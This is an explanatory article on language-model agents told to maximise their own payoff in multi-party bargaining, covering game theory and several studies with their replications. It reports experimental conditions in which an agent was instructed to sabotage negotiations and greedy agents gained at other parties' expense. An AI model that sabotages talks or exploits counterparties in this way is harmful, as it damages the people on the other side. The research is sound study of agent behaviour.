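# Self-interested language-model agents in multi-party bargaining

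## What multi-party bargaining is and what self-interest means for an agent

Multi-party bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Departments do it when they divide a budget, and more than 170 countries did it for seven years before they agreed the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases (Program on Negotiation, *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?*). Firms already use language-model agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to respond to text with text of its own. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, information and a goal, and lets it act over several turns. The person or organisation it bargains for is its principal.

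Most principals presumably want an agent that looks after their own side. The simplest way to get one is a self-interest instruction, which is a prompt (the text the model receives) telling the agent to maximise its own payoff or its principal's. This instruction only partly determines how the agent behaves, because an agent can pursue the same goal by bargaining in many ways. The same way of bargaining also leads to different results under different rules.

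### How a language model becomes a bargaining party

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompts for a five-party game, adapted from an earlier six-party game about a contested project. One party is SkyDrop Logistics, a company that wants a city to approve kerbside freight hubs. The agent playing SkyDrop receives a system prompt, a standing text that names the parties, lists five issues with four options each, and explains the rules. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, with one option per issue, and the others vote. The game ends when four of the five parties, counting the proposer, support a deal.

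The rest of the system prompt is for SkyDrop alone. It gives the company's score for every option: 44 points for its favourite environmental rule, 26 for its favourite workforce plan, and 10 for its best option on each of the other three issues, for a maximum of 100. If SkyDrop settles for its second choice on the environment, worth 27, and gets its first choice on every other issue, it scores 83. If no deal passes, it gets 62. The prompt states the goal as follows: "Your goal is to end this negotiation with the highest score you can."

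Whenever SkyDrop has to act, a controlling program sends the model this standing text, a record of the most recent rounds, and an instruction to propose or to vote. The model's reply has a fixed format with three parts: private reasoning, a sentence or two for the other parties to read, and the action itself, which is either a list of options or a yes-or-no vote. The program adds the action and the public sentences to the shared record, keeps the reasoning out of it, counts the votes and moves on. Sarker and colleagues write the basic call as

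Output = LLM(*C*, *H*, *D*),

where *C* is the party's context, *H* the recent history and *D* the instruction for the present action. The model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. Whatever makes it SkyDrop in round nine has to be in the text that it receives in round nine, so a change of wording or a shortened record can change the bargainer.

Other researchers vary this setup. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), one buyer and one seller haggle over a car, and each agent sees the whole dialogue at every turn. In the many-party market of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), each agent keeps a separate memory and sees only the exchanges it took part in. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) describe agents that exchange messages labelled by type, such as offer, counter-offer, accept, reject and disclose. They also ran 30 trials of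 free conversation with each of two models, where their software at first missed some of the agreements. After an audit, one model's success rate was about 97%. Experimenters partly decide what counts as an offer or an acceptance, and a careless decision can make agents look worse at bargaining than they are.

### Ninety points and three parties

Suppose that agents A, B and C can divide 90 points among themselves, in whole points. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, here the points that the party gets. Without a deal, each agent gets a fallback payoff of 20. Negotiation writers call the option behind this payoff a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The fallbacks add up to 60, so a deal that hands out all 90 points yields a surplus of 30. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts business-school negotiation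 exercises, defines the surplus of party *i* with payoff *u*ᵢ and fallback *b*ᵢ as *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, and the total surplus as the sum over all parties.

Suppose A is the proposer, the party that makes the offer, and has one final offer, which needs everyone's consent. B has no reason to prefer a deal that gives it exactly its fallback of 20, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a party with nothing to gain may walk away to avoid risk or effort. B's acceptance threshold, the lowest payoff at which it takes a deal, is therefore 21, and so is C's. If A cares only about its own points, it proposes 48 for itself and 21 for each of the others, and they accept. The deal is a mutual gain because every party ends above its fallback, and it is Pareto-efficient because no change could help one party without hurting another.

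If two votes are now enough to pass a deal, A needs only one partner, so it proposes 69 for itself, 21 for B and 0 for C. B votes yes, C votes no, and the deal passes. C gets 0 instead of its fallback of 20, because the fallback applies only when there is no deal. The outcome is still Pareto-efficient, but it is no longer a mutual gain, because relative to the fallbacks A gains 49, B gains 1 and C loses 20. A's gain is larger than the entire surplus because part of it comes from C's loss.

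A strategy is a rule that says what an agent does after each possible history of the bargaining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* likens it to a complete contingency plan. B's strategy in the example above is "accept 21 or more, refuse anything less". An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The strategies behind the unanimous deal form an equilibrium. If A asks for 49, another party is offered only 20 and refuses, and A's share drops to 20. If B turns down 21, it gets 20.

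The game has other equilibria. Suppose B and C both refuse anything under 30, and A proposes 30 each. Again, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The usual objection is that B's threat to refuse is empty, because B would do better to accept an offer of 25 in the final round. Game theorists remove such threats by backward induction, which means working out the best choice at the last decision and then at each earlier one. With thresholds of 21, this leaves 48 for A and 21 each for B and C. But this reasoning holds only if B would take the 25. If B is a language model that refuses it, for whatever reason, the threat is real, and a proposer who relies on backward induction loses the deal.

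A third party makes it possible to form a coalition, a group large enough to pass a deal or acting together to get one, so the proposer can choose whom to satisfy. If A and B alone were sharing 60 points, with the same fallbacks, A's final offer would be 39 for itself and 21 for B, and A would need B's agreement under any voting rule. Now suppose C joins them with a fallback of only 10. When all must agree, A keeps 58 and offers B 21 and C 11, so B's better fallback earns it ten points more than C. When two votes suffice, A keeps 79, offers C 11 and gives B nothing, because B's better fallback means that A would have to offer it more than C. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) derive the general pattern for three players under majority rule in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*.

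If talks can continue, a deal that excludes one party is unstable. However two parties split the 90 points, one of them gets 45 or less, so the outsider can offer that party one point more and still keep at least 44. The newly excluded party can then do the same, and the cycle ends only when the rules stop it or the parties are exhausted. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiparty Negotiations* (2014) make this point and add that a party's alternative to agreement is often a deal among the others. C's real prospects may therefore be worse than its nominal fallback payoff of 20. If C expects A and B to settle without it in the next round, it has reason to accept 15 now, which puts its acceptance threshold below that payoff.

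### Selfish goals, competitive conduct and bad results

People call an agent selfish because of its goal, the way it bargains, or what happened to everybody else, and none of these guarantees another. A self-interested goal concerns what the agent tries to maximise. Competitive conduct concerns how it bargains, and includes steep demands, slow concessions, bluffs, threats and leaving someone out. The group result is what all the parties end up with.

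A proposer in the unanimous game may care only about its own points and be unsure whether B and C will both accept 21. If it puts the chance that both accept at *p*, asking for 48 is worth 48*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 28*p*, on average. If it is certain that an even split would pass, proposing one is worth 30, which is better whenever *p* is below 10/28, about 36%. A perfectly selfish agent may therefore offer 30 each because it doubts that B and C would accept less, so nobody can tell from the offer alone whether the proposer is selfish.

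Repetition gives selfish agents another reason to cooperate. In the standard two-player prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the game is played once, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the game instead repeats indefinitely, with a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. Defecting then gains a player one point now but loses one point in every later round, so the player does at least as well by cooperating as long as a point in the next round is worth at least half a point now. If both players know which round is the last, backward induction removes this reason to cooperate, because defection is best in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first.

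Bargaining over several issues adds a third reason. Zhu and colleagues distinguish value creation, which enlarges the total surplus, from value claiming, which enlarges one party's share of it. In the 90-point game, parties can only claim value. In SkyDrop's game, they can also create it by giving way on issues that matter little to them in return for gains on issues that matter a lot, so a self-interested agent has good reason to look for such trades.

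Experimenters can also give agents the same goal but different negotiating styles. Sarker and colleagues give all their honest parties the same sentence about the highest score, but add one of two descriptions of how to negotiate. The "hard bargainer" rejects, by default, any package that only just clears its threshold. The "pragmatic deal-maker" takes a package that clears its threshold and includes one or two of its favourite options. If an experiment compares "selfish" with "cooperative" agents and the selfish prompt also asks for toughness, the experimenter cannot attribute the difference in results to the goal.

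Conversely, a group can do badly without any selfishness. Suppose a proposer is instructed to give everyone the same gain but wrongly believes that C's fallback is 0. It proposes 37, 37 and 16, which it believes makes the gains as equal as whole points allow. C refuses, everybody gets 20, and the surplus of 30 is lost. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call it miscoordination when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance, but the training gave them conflicting rules, so the failure rate is little evidence of how often miscoordination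 happens elsewhere.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish symmetric objectives from identical ones, which matters for every experiment with a self-interest instruction. Two agents that each want to win a prize only one can have are pursuing symmetric objectives. Agents that are all told to "maximise your own payoff" are in the same position, so they may want opposite outcomes even though their instructions are identical.

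Whether a result is bad depends on the measure as well. Albayaydh and Zhao use an efficiency ratio, the parties' total payoff divided by the highest total possible, and a separate test of individual rationality, which a deal passes if no party falls below its no-deal payoff. In the 90-point game the measures come apart:

| Outcome for A, B and C | Efficiency ratio | Pareto-efficient | Nobody below fallback | Mutual gain |
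|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 21, 21 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| 30, 30, 30 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| 69, 21, 0 | 100% | yes | no | no |
| No deal: 20, 20, 20 | 67% | no | yes | no |

A study that counts only agreements or total points would record 69, 21 and 0 as a complete success, but C's principal would probably disagree because C got 0 points.

### Different strategies and unequal outcomes

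Agents with the same kind of goal have heterogeneous strategies when they follow different rules of play. Payoffs alone don't show whether strategies differ. Suppose A, B and C all follow the rule "as proposer, offer just enough to win the votes you need and keep the rest; as responder, accept 21 or more". Under majority voting, with A proposing, they still end with 69, 21 and 0. If B had proposed instead, B would have received the 69, so the gap comes entirely from their roles. Agents with different strategies can also receive equal payoffs. If B accepts 21 or more, C accepts 30 or more, and A offers them 30 each, all three end with 30. The difference between B and C stays hidden until somebody offers 25.

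Agents with the same goal may act differently because of their role, the model behind them, their principal's instructions, the history of play, or chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different offers on different runs. A strategy specifies how to act after every possible history, and it can also specify how to act in each role and include random choices. Two agents may therefore act differently because of history, role, or chance while following the same strategy. Changing the model or the instructions can change the strategy itself.

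In practice this distinction is hard to draw, because an agent generates each turn from text that includes the record of past turns. A chance remark in the first round can lead two copies of an agent to play differently for the rest of the game, so that they look like different characters. To find out whether they are, an experimenter has to give both the same role and the same record, and run each many times rather than once.

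## How an instruction to maximise one's own payoff changes the bargaining

The most direct way to test the effect of a self-interest instruction is to change the goal in the prompt while keeping the game and the model fixed. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; final version at NeurIPS 2024) did this with six parties bargaining over a building project. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the percentages are no guide to how current models would behave. The experiment is still a good starting point because its prompts and score sheets are public and two other groups have rerun it on newer models, with mixed results.

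### Six parties and 720 deals

The game comes from HarborCo, a role-play that teachers use in negotiation classes. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It bargains with the ministry that would pay a grant, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, the local workers' union, the neighbouring cities and the governor. They negotiate five issues: the size of the grant (four options), the location (three), the environmental impact (three), compensation for the neighbouring cities (five) and hiring rules (four). These options allow 720 possible deals.

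Every party has a secret score sheet with a maximum of 100 points and an acceptance threshold. Eventix gets 35 points for the largest grant, and its threshold is 55. The Green Alliance gets 55 points for a project that enhances the environment, 45 for building on land and none for anything else, and its threshold is 50. A deal passes if it satisfies at least five of the six parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both hold a veto. Abdelnabi and colleagues count 720 possible deals, of which 55 pass and 12 satisfy everybody. If there is no deal, each party's payoff equals its threshold.

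Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal, which is worth 100 to itself, 19 to the ministry and 0 to the Green Alliance. The agents then negotiate for 24 rounds. One agent speaks in each round, and every agent speaks four times. An agent sees the last six public messages, its own score sheet and the private plan it wrote on its previous turn. After the last round, Eventix makes a final offer, which is the only one that counts.

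In one game, GPT-4 played Eventix with cooperative instructions and considered a deal worth 58 points to it. It noticed that the ministry wanted a different location and conceded, which lowered its own score to 52, below its threshold. It then cut the neighbouring cities' compensation from £200 million to £100 million, which raised its score to 57. According to the score sheets, this cut lowered the cities' score from 50 to 35, just above their threshold of 31. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute this to a failure to search for a more balanced proposal. The game shows that an agent with a cooperative prompt can still raise its own score by lowering another party's.

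### Self-interest as a weight

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent's goal with a formula:

*f*(deal) = own weight × own score + the sum, over the other parties, of (weight on that party × estimated score of that party)

The agent is supposed to pick the deal with the highest *f* among those that score above its own threshold. This value combines the agent's own score with the other parties' scores, which it has to estimate because the score sheets are secret. A compromising agent gives itself no more weight than it gives any other party, while an agent with a self-interest instruction, called "greedy", gives itself far more.

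Suppose deal X gives an agent 80 points and the other parties 200 in total, while deal Y gives it 60 and the others 300. If the agent gives everyone's points a weight of 1, X is worth 280 and Y is worth 360, so it proposes Y. If it raises the weight on its own points to 10, X is worth 1,000 and Y is worth 900, so it proposes X. Its choice switches at a weight of 5, where both deals are worth 600.

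The weights in this formula describe the behaviour that the experimenters wanted the wording of their prompts to produce. They appear neither in the prompts nor in the controlling program, and nobody computes the formula during the game. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of changing a weight by a known amount.

As in the 90-point game, an offer alone can't show whether an agent is greedy, because an agent with equal weights that wrongly thinks X gives the others 290 points will also propose X. The formula differs from ordinary payoff maximisation because it has no term for the chance that a deal passes. An agent that puts a weight of 10 on its own payoff will propose X even if X has no chance of passing.

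### What the prompts actually changed

The experimenters kept the scores, thresholds and voting rules the same and changed only the wording of the prompts. At every turn, they tell a compromising agent to aim for a balanced agreement, show flexibility, empathise with the other parties' concerns and treat reaching agreement as very important. They tell a greedy agent that it puts little weight on accommodating others and wants to maximise its score. It may use any negotiation tactic, and it might compromise only on the issues that matter least to it. They also warn it not to ruin the deal completely, so the prompt describes sensible self-interest more closely than the formula does.

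The baseline agent is strongly encouraged to cooperate, and there is no neutral condition. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from adding the selfish wording, removing the cooperative wording, or both.

The greedy prompt also changes how the agent reasons before it speaks. A compromising agent must first add up its scores in a private scratchpad and think about what the others may prefer. The greedy agent's scratchpad instructions omit both steps and instead tell it to observe the others and look for a move that might maximise its score. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed the step about other parties' preferences from the cooperative prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 60%. Omitting that step could therefore account for some of the damage they attribute to greed.

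Adding steps could do even more harm. In another cooperative version, each agent also had to calculate what the recent proposals were worth to it and list three candidate deals before choosing one. The success rate was 15%, because the agents tended to choose deals that scored well for themselves, even though all of them were still instructed to compromise. A prompt that focuses an agent on its own score can apparently make it bargain selfishly without mentioning selfishness.

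### What greed did to GPT-4's deals

When all six agents were compromising, 81% of games ended with a deal acceptable to at least five parties, including both veto holders. The rate was 57% when one party, the environmental group, which wanted constraints on the project, was greedy. It was 65% with two greedy parties that stood to benefit from the project, and 27% with a greedy proposer. In a condition that the NeurIPS version adds to those in the June 2024 preprint, all six agents were greedy and the rate was 26%. The last two rates are probably so close because the proposer alone makes the offer that counts.

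GPT-4 with a greedy proposer succeeded less often than a mechanical routine that Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated without a language model. In that routine, the parties take turns changing the latest deal, one option at a time, until it meets their own threshold. The routine succeeded 37% of the time.

The reported number of games is 20 per condition, but some conditions must have had a different number, because no whole number of successes out of 20 gives 81%. If 20 is roughly right, the gap between 81% and 27% is about four standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone. The gap between 81% and 57% is under two standard errors, and the gap between 81% and 65% is little more than one. The greedy proposer therefore clearly reduced agreement, but the evidence that greed in the other seats did so is weak.

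Instructing one party to sabotage the talks lowered the success rate about as much as instructing it to be greedy. In two further conditions, the instructions told the environmental group to sabotage the deal and promised it a higher score if the talks failed. The success rates were 63% and 58%, compared with 57% when the group was greedy.

Abdelnabi and colleagues scored each proposal in two ways to check whether the greedy prompt changed what agents proposed as well as how often they agreed. The own score is the proposal's payoff to the agent that made it, and the collective score is the average payoff across all six parties. In the example above, X has an own score of 80 and a collective score of about 47, while Y scores 60 on both. The environmental group's own score was lowest when it was compromising and higher when it was greedy, and its greedy proposals still had a fairly high collective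 score. With the greedy prompt, GPT-4 made more selfish offers but still proposed deals that others might accept.

The compromising agents often gave the greedy one what it wanted. In one game, the parties converged on the Green Alliance's two demands, building on land and enhancing the environment, which are worth nothing to Eventix. That deal would have left Eventix with 44 points, so it raised the grant to £2 billion and halved the compensation for the neighbouring cities, which brought its score to exactly 55. On the published score sheets, this final offer is worth 100 to the Green Alliance and 54 to the ministry, which has a veto and a threshold of 65, so the deal fails. In another game with the same two concessions, Eventix offered a deal worth only 49 to itself. These games illustrate the observation by Abdelnabi and colleagues that the talks may over-reward the greedy party at the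 expense of the others or of the proposer.

A greedy agent can benefit its principal even if greed lowers the agreement rate. Because each party's fallback equals its threshold, its average gain is the agreement rate times its average margin above the threshold in the deals that pass. For the proposer, the rate fell from 81% to 27%, so greed benefits its principal if the average margin more than triples. That increase may be only a few points, since the cooperative GPT-4 in the earlier example was ready to settle for 57, a margin of 2, and three times 2 is 6. For the environmental group, the margin has to grow by a factor of about 1.4. The instruction quite possibly served these principals well while causing most of the negotiations to fail, with the other parties bearing much of the loss.

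### Rerunning the game

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran the same variants on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, with 20 games per condition. The table gives the share of games that ended with a deal acceptable to at least five parties, alongside Abdelnabi and colleagues' results for GPT-4.

| Who is greedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
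|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| The proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two beneficiaries | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Everybody | 26% | 50% | 15% |

Every model did worse with a greedy proposer, or with all agents greedy, than with compromising agents, though the size of the effect varied widely. When all agents were greedy, Qwen's successes fell from 17 to 3, a drop that chance can't plausibly explain. GPT-4o mini's fell from 11 to 10, which is negligible.

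With a single greedy environmental group, both new models reached agreement more often. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that one stubborn party may push the others into earlier concessions or broader coalitions. Abdelnabi and colleagues had noticed that greedy agents state their top priorities more clearly, which might also help a proposer find a deal. But agreements rose only from 11 games to 16 for GPT-4o mini, which is less than two standard errors, and from 17 to 19 for Qwen. I would want to see a few hundred games before trying to explain the difference.

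The jump from 11 successes to 19 when two beneficiaries were greedy is harder to attribute to chance, at more than three standard errors. But it appears only with GPT-4o mini, and the initial 11 may be low by chance. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, ran the compromising game with the same model and got 8 successes in 10. Against a baseline of 80%, most of the apparent benefit of greed disappears.

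The effect on offers replicated better than the effect on agreement. In Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' games, the environmental group again kept a higher score when it was greedy. By the last round, its score was about 13 points above the group's score with GPT-4o mini and about 25 points above it with Qwen. They conclude that Qwen plays the greedy role more strongly, which is consistent with its collapse when all six agents were greedy.

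Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found faults in the original scoring. The evaluation program lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points in every game, although under the prompt's rules the proposer earned a 10-point bonus only if all six parties agreed. The program would therefore have counted the offer that gave Eventix 49 points as acceptable to Eventix even without unanimity. If the proposer's final offer was unreadable, the program used its last readable one instead, which also inflated the success rate. And if an agent left out the marks around its public answer, the program showed its private reasoning to everybody. This mostly affected weaker models, since GPT-4 kept to the format. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected the faults and don't think they invalidate the original results, but the old and new percentages are not strictly comparable. The number of acceptable deals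 is also in doubt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55 in the basic game, as in the original, while García and colleagues count 77 after correcting what they describe as a bug.

García and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the agents never vote. The program compares the final offer with each party's threshold and records a yes or a no, so the other five agents can affect the outcome only by writing something that changes the proposer's offer. To test how much those messages mattered, García and colleagues removed them and had the proposer work alone from the game's description. With GPT-4o mini, the lone proposer succeeded in 9 of 10 games when it made its final offer after one round of reasoning, and in 8 of 10 after six rounds. With all six agents, the proposer also succeeded in 8 of 10. The description already reveals that environmentalists want environmental protection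 and that the neighbouring cities want compensation, which is apparently enough to guess a workable compromise.

This explains much of the table. A greedy proposer directly changes the offer that counts, and this lowered agreement with all three models. Greedy agents in other roles can influence the outcome only through messages that the proposer may not need, and their effect on agreement was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The game also provides little evidence about how agents respond to a selfish offer, because no agent ever has to decide whether to accept one.

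The deals that pass also leave little room for mutual improvement. García and colleagues found that 62 of their 77 acceptable deals are Pareto-efficient, so greed among these deals mostly moves points between parties rather than enlarging the surplus. Consistent with this, they found the most unequal proposals in the greedy games, although they attribute this to most of those proposals not being acceptable.

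Newer models also do much better at the cooperative version. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested two models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One found a deal acceptable to at least five parties in 95% of games and to all six in 55%, while the other did so in 90% and 65%. Both played only with compromising instructions, so we don't know whether better reasoning would lead a greedy proposer to ask for more or to infer sooner that asking for more loses the ministry's support.

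### When nobody asks for cooperation

All these comparisons start from agents that were explicitly asked to cooperate. An agent that represents a firm may well be told neither to cooperate nor to be greedy. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, studied this case in role-plays where each party had a fallback option. Without explicit instructions to cooperate, the success rate was 50–80% lower than with them, and 50–60% lower than the human rates in earlier studies. They also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly by giving the agents personality traits, but agreeableness had a marginal effect and the other traits had no systematic one.

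If these are relative reductions, an 80% success rate would fall to between 16% and 40%, about the same as GPT-4's rate with a greedy proposer. That would suggest that removing the cooperative wording caused much of the harm in the project game, and that adding the selfish wording mattered less. The published abstract does not name the models or give the number of games or parties, so this is only a hypothesis worth testing.

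Agents may also harm the group because they can't see what the others need. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain with four agents: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer. In each of 20 periods, each agent decides, without bargaining, how many units to order from the next stage up. It pays 0.5 for every unit in stock and 1.0 for every unit it owes a customer, and aims to keep its own cost down. A small rise in customer demand can lead each stage to order a little extra, so the swings in orders grow on their way to the manufacturer.

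Jiang and colleagues ran each set-up 32 times, using DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as the weaker models and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the stronger ones. When agents saw only their own situation, replacing one weaker agent above the retailer with a stronger one lowered that agent's cost but raised the cost of the whole chain. They call this self-interested behaviour. The pattern disappeared when all agents could see everyone's stock and unfilled orders. Total cost also fell, from 751 to 585 for four DeepSeek-V3 agents and from 567 to 412 for four GPT-5 agents.

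The experimenters changed the agents' goal along with their information, so we can't conclude that transparency makes agents less selfish. In the version with shared information, they told the agents to use it "to make globally optimal decisions", while in the other version the agents had to decide solely on their own local state. An agent that can't see its neighbours' stock can also do little to help them, whatever its goal, so its behaviour is poor evidence of selfishness. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to show the agents the whole chain and tell them to minimise only their own costs.

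## How well agents pursue the payoff they are told to maximise

An agent can care only about its own payoff and still be bad at earning it. The project game is a poor test of this because its agents never have to answer an offer. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, a game in which three players trade coloured chips, every offer gets an answer, and many trades make both sides richer. The study compared 216 people with two language models and a program written for the game.

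### The chip game

Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody. There are one, two or three other colours, depending on the version, and the software draws their values separately for each player, with every value from $0.10 to $1.00 equally likely. Players know the range and can see each other's holdings, but they don't know each other's values.

The three players take turns making proposals, three each, for a total of nine per game. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two players privately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. The players do not talk to each other. A player's payoff is the increase in the total value of its chips by the end of the game, or zero if that value has fallen.

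Suppose A values blue chips at $0.20 each, B values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If A swaps five blue chips for five of B's green ones, A gives up $1.00 and receives $2.50, a gain of $1.50. B gives up $2.50 and receives $4.50, a gain of $2.00. The total gain is $3.50, or $0.70 for every blue chip that moves from A to B. The number of green chips B gives in return affects only how that total is divided. If B gives eight instead of five, A gains $3.00 and B gains $0.50.

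For each version of the game, Qian and colleagues recruited 24 groups of three people, who played two games each. Every player received $4 plus their surplus from one of the two games. The experimenters then replayed the same starting positions with groups of only GPT-4o agents, only Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, or only the specially written program. No group mixed different kinds of player, so the results show how each kind does against others like it.

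### A rule for selfish trading

The program is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it holds probabilities about what it doesn't know and revises them as evidence comes in. Here, the unknowns are the other players' values. If agent *i* offers *x* chips of colour *g* for *y* chips of colour *r*, its own gain is

*v*ᵢ(*r*) × *y* − *v*ᵢ(*g*) × *x*,

where *v*ᵢ is the value it puts on one chip of that colour. It assumes that another player *j* accepts whenever *j* has the chips and would profit, that is, whenever *v*ⱼ(*g*) × *x* is greater than *v*ⱼ(*r*) × *y*. Adding up its beliefs over all the values at which at least one player would accept gives the probability of a trade. The agent then makes the offer with the highest

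probability of acceptance × own gain.

Suppose A opens the two-colour game and knows nothing about the others' values. If it offers five blue for five green, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the other two accepts, so its expected gain is 0.80 × $1.50, or $1.20. Asking for seven green for the same five blue lowers the chance to 56% but raises the gain to $2.50, for an expected $1.39. Asking for eight lowers the expected gain to $1.19. A's best opening offer is a larger trade, ten blue for ten green, which has the same 80% chance as five for five and doubles the gain, for an expected $2.41. If B accepts, A gains $3.00 and B gains $4.00, so B gains more even though the offer was chosen only to maximise A's expected payoff.

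After each reply, the agents discard every value that the reply contradicts and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Anyone who values blue above $0.50 would have accepted ten for ten, so if both players refuse, A concludes that they both value blue between $0.10 and $0.50. If A could propose again immediately, its best offer would be ten blue for seven green.

The rule is short-sighted because it considers only the gain from the present trade. It also relies on the others accepting any profitable offer. In a group of Bayesian agents they always do, but people sometimes refuse such offers, so the rule might do worse against them.

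### The most a group could gain

Qian and colleagues measured each group's surplus against an upper bound. To find the bound, a computer that knows everybody's values looks for the final holdings *a*ᵢ(*g*) that maximise the total value

Σ *v*ᵢ(*g*) × *a*ᵢ(*g*), summed over all players and colours.

The largest possible surplus is the highest total value that any reallocation of chips could reach, minus the total starting value. The reallocation can't create or destroy chips, give any player a negative holding, or leave anyone with less value than they started with. No player has the information to calculate this surplus. Qian and colleagues also cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which implies that no bargaining procedure with private information can guarantee an efficient result while giving everybody a reason to be honest. Capturing 100% of the surplus is therefore not a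 realistic target.

Short-sighted selfishness can also keep a group below the bound. Suppose the third player, C, values blue at $0.30. The best outcome moves all the blue chips to B, which yields $7.00 from A's chips and $6.00 from C's. B's ten green chips are just enough for this, because A needs at least four to be no worse off and C needs six. But if A opens by trading ten blue chips for ten green, B has no green chips left to trade for C's blue ones. No profitable trade remains, and the group ends with $7.00 out of $13.00, or 54%.

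### Similar totals from different bargaining

The table shows the average share of the bound that each kind of group reached, by number of chip colours. With the "refined" prompt, the model generates several candidate offers, then chooses among them in a second call.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
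| GPT-4o, refined prompt | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents clearly did best with three and four colours. With two colours, Qian and colleagues found no clear difference in their tests between these agents and either humans or GPT-4o. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse.

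However, GPT-4o reached its total very differently from the humans. In the three-colour game, the proposer of a completed trade gained an average of $3.17 in Bayesian groups, $1.21 in human groups and $0.44 in GPT-4o groups. In these trades, GPT-4o gave an average of 1.8 chips for each chip it received, while humans traded at close to one for one. Human offers were also refused more often than the models' offers. The refused human offers were greedier, asking for more chips than they gave and promising the proposer $1.83.

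A one-for-one swap can look fair and still divide the money unequally, as the trade between A and B shows. Players can't see each other's values, so the only equality they can check is the number of chips. Qian and colleagues suggest that people expect others to reject unfair offers. The Bayesian agents often had offers refused too, but they still earned the most. In this game a refusal uses up one turn and reveals something about the others' values, but in a continuing relationship it might also reduce goodwill.

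GPT-4o made concessions even though the prompt told the proposer "Your goal is to make as much money as possible" and forbade offers that would lose money. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro still made losing offers. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro's proposers lost an average of $0.31 on accepted trades.

Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative dialogue, caution, or a learned dislike of unequal outcomes may explain the concessions, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the apparent generosity may also be miscalculation. Human proposers saw on the screen what their holdings would be worth if the trade went through, while the basic prompt gave the models the formula and left them to do the arithmetic. Responders had less to calculate because their prompt stated exactly how much the offer would change their wealth.

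The group total also doesn't show how much a principal could lose from its agent's concessions. In a group of copies, each agent proposes three times and answers six offers, so it tends to get back as responder what it gives away as proposer. A GPT-4o agent that gives nearly two chips for one would probably do badly against a Bayesian trader, which would accept all its generous offers and make no generous offers in return. Qian and colleagues warn of such exploitation, but they couldn't measure it because they had no mixed groups.

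An agent that accepts trades too readily can miss better ones, even when it plays against copies of itself. In one game, a player took nine blue chips for nine red ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this "forced regret", because an earlier decision ruled out a better trade, and they often found it in the language models. The classification uses hindsight, so a single case doesn't prove that the agent chose badly, but the frequency of such cases suggests that the models gave too little weight to the option of waiting.

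### Newer models in the same game

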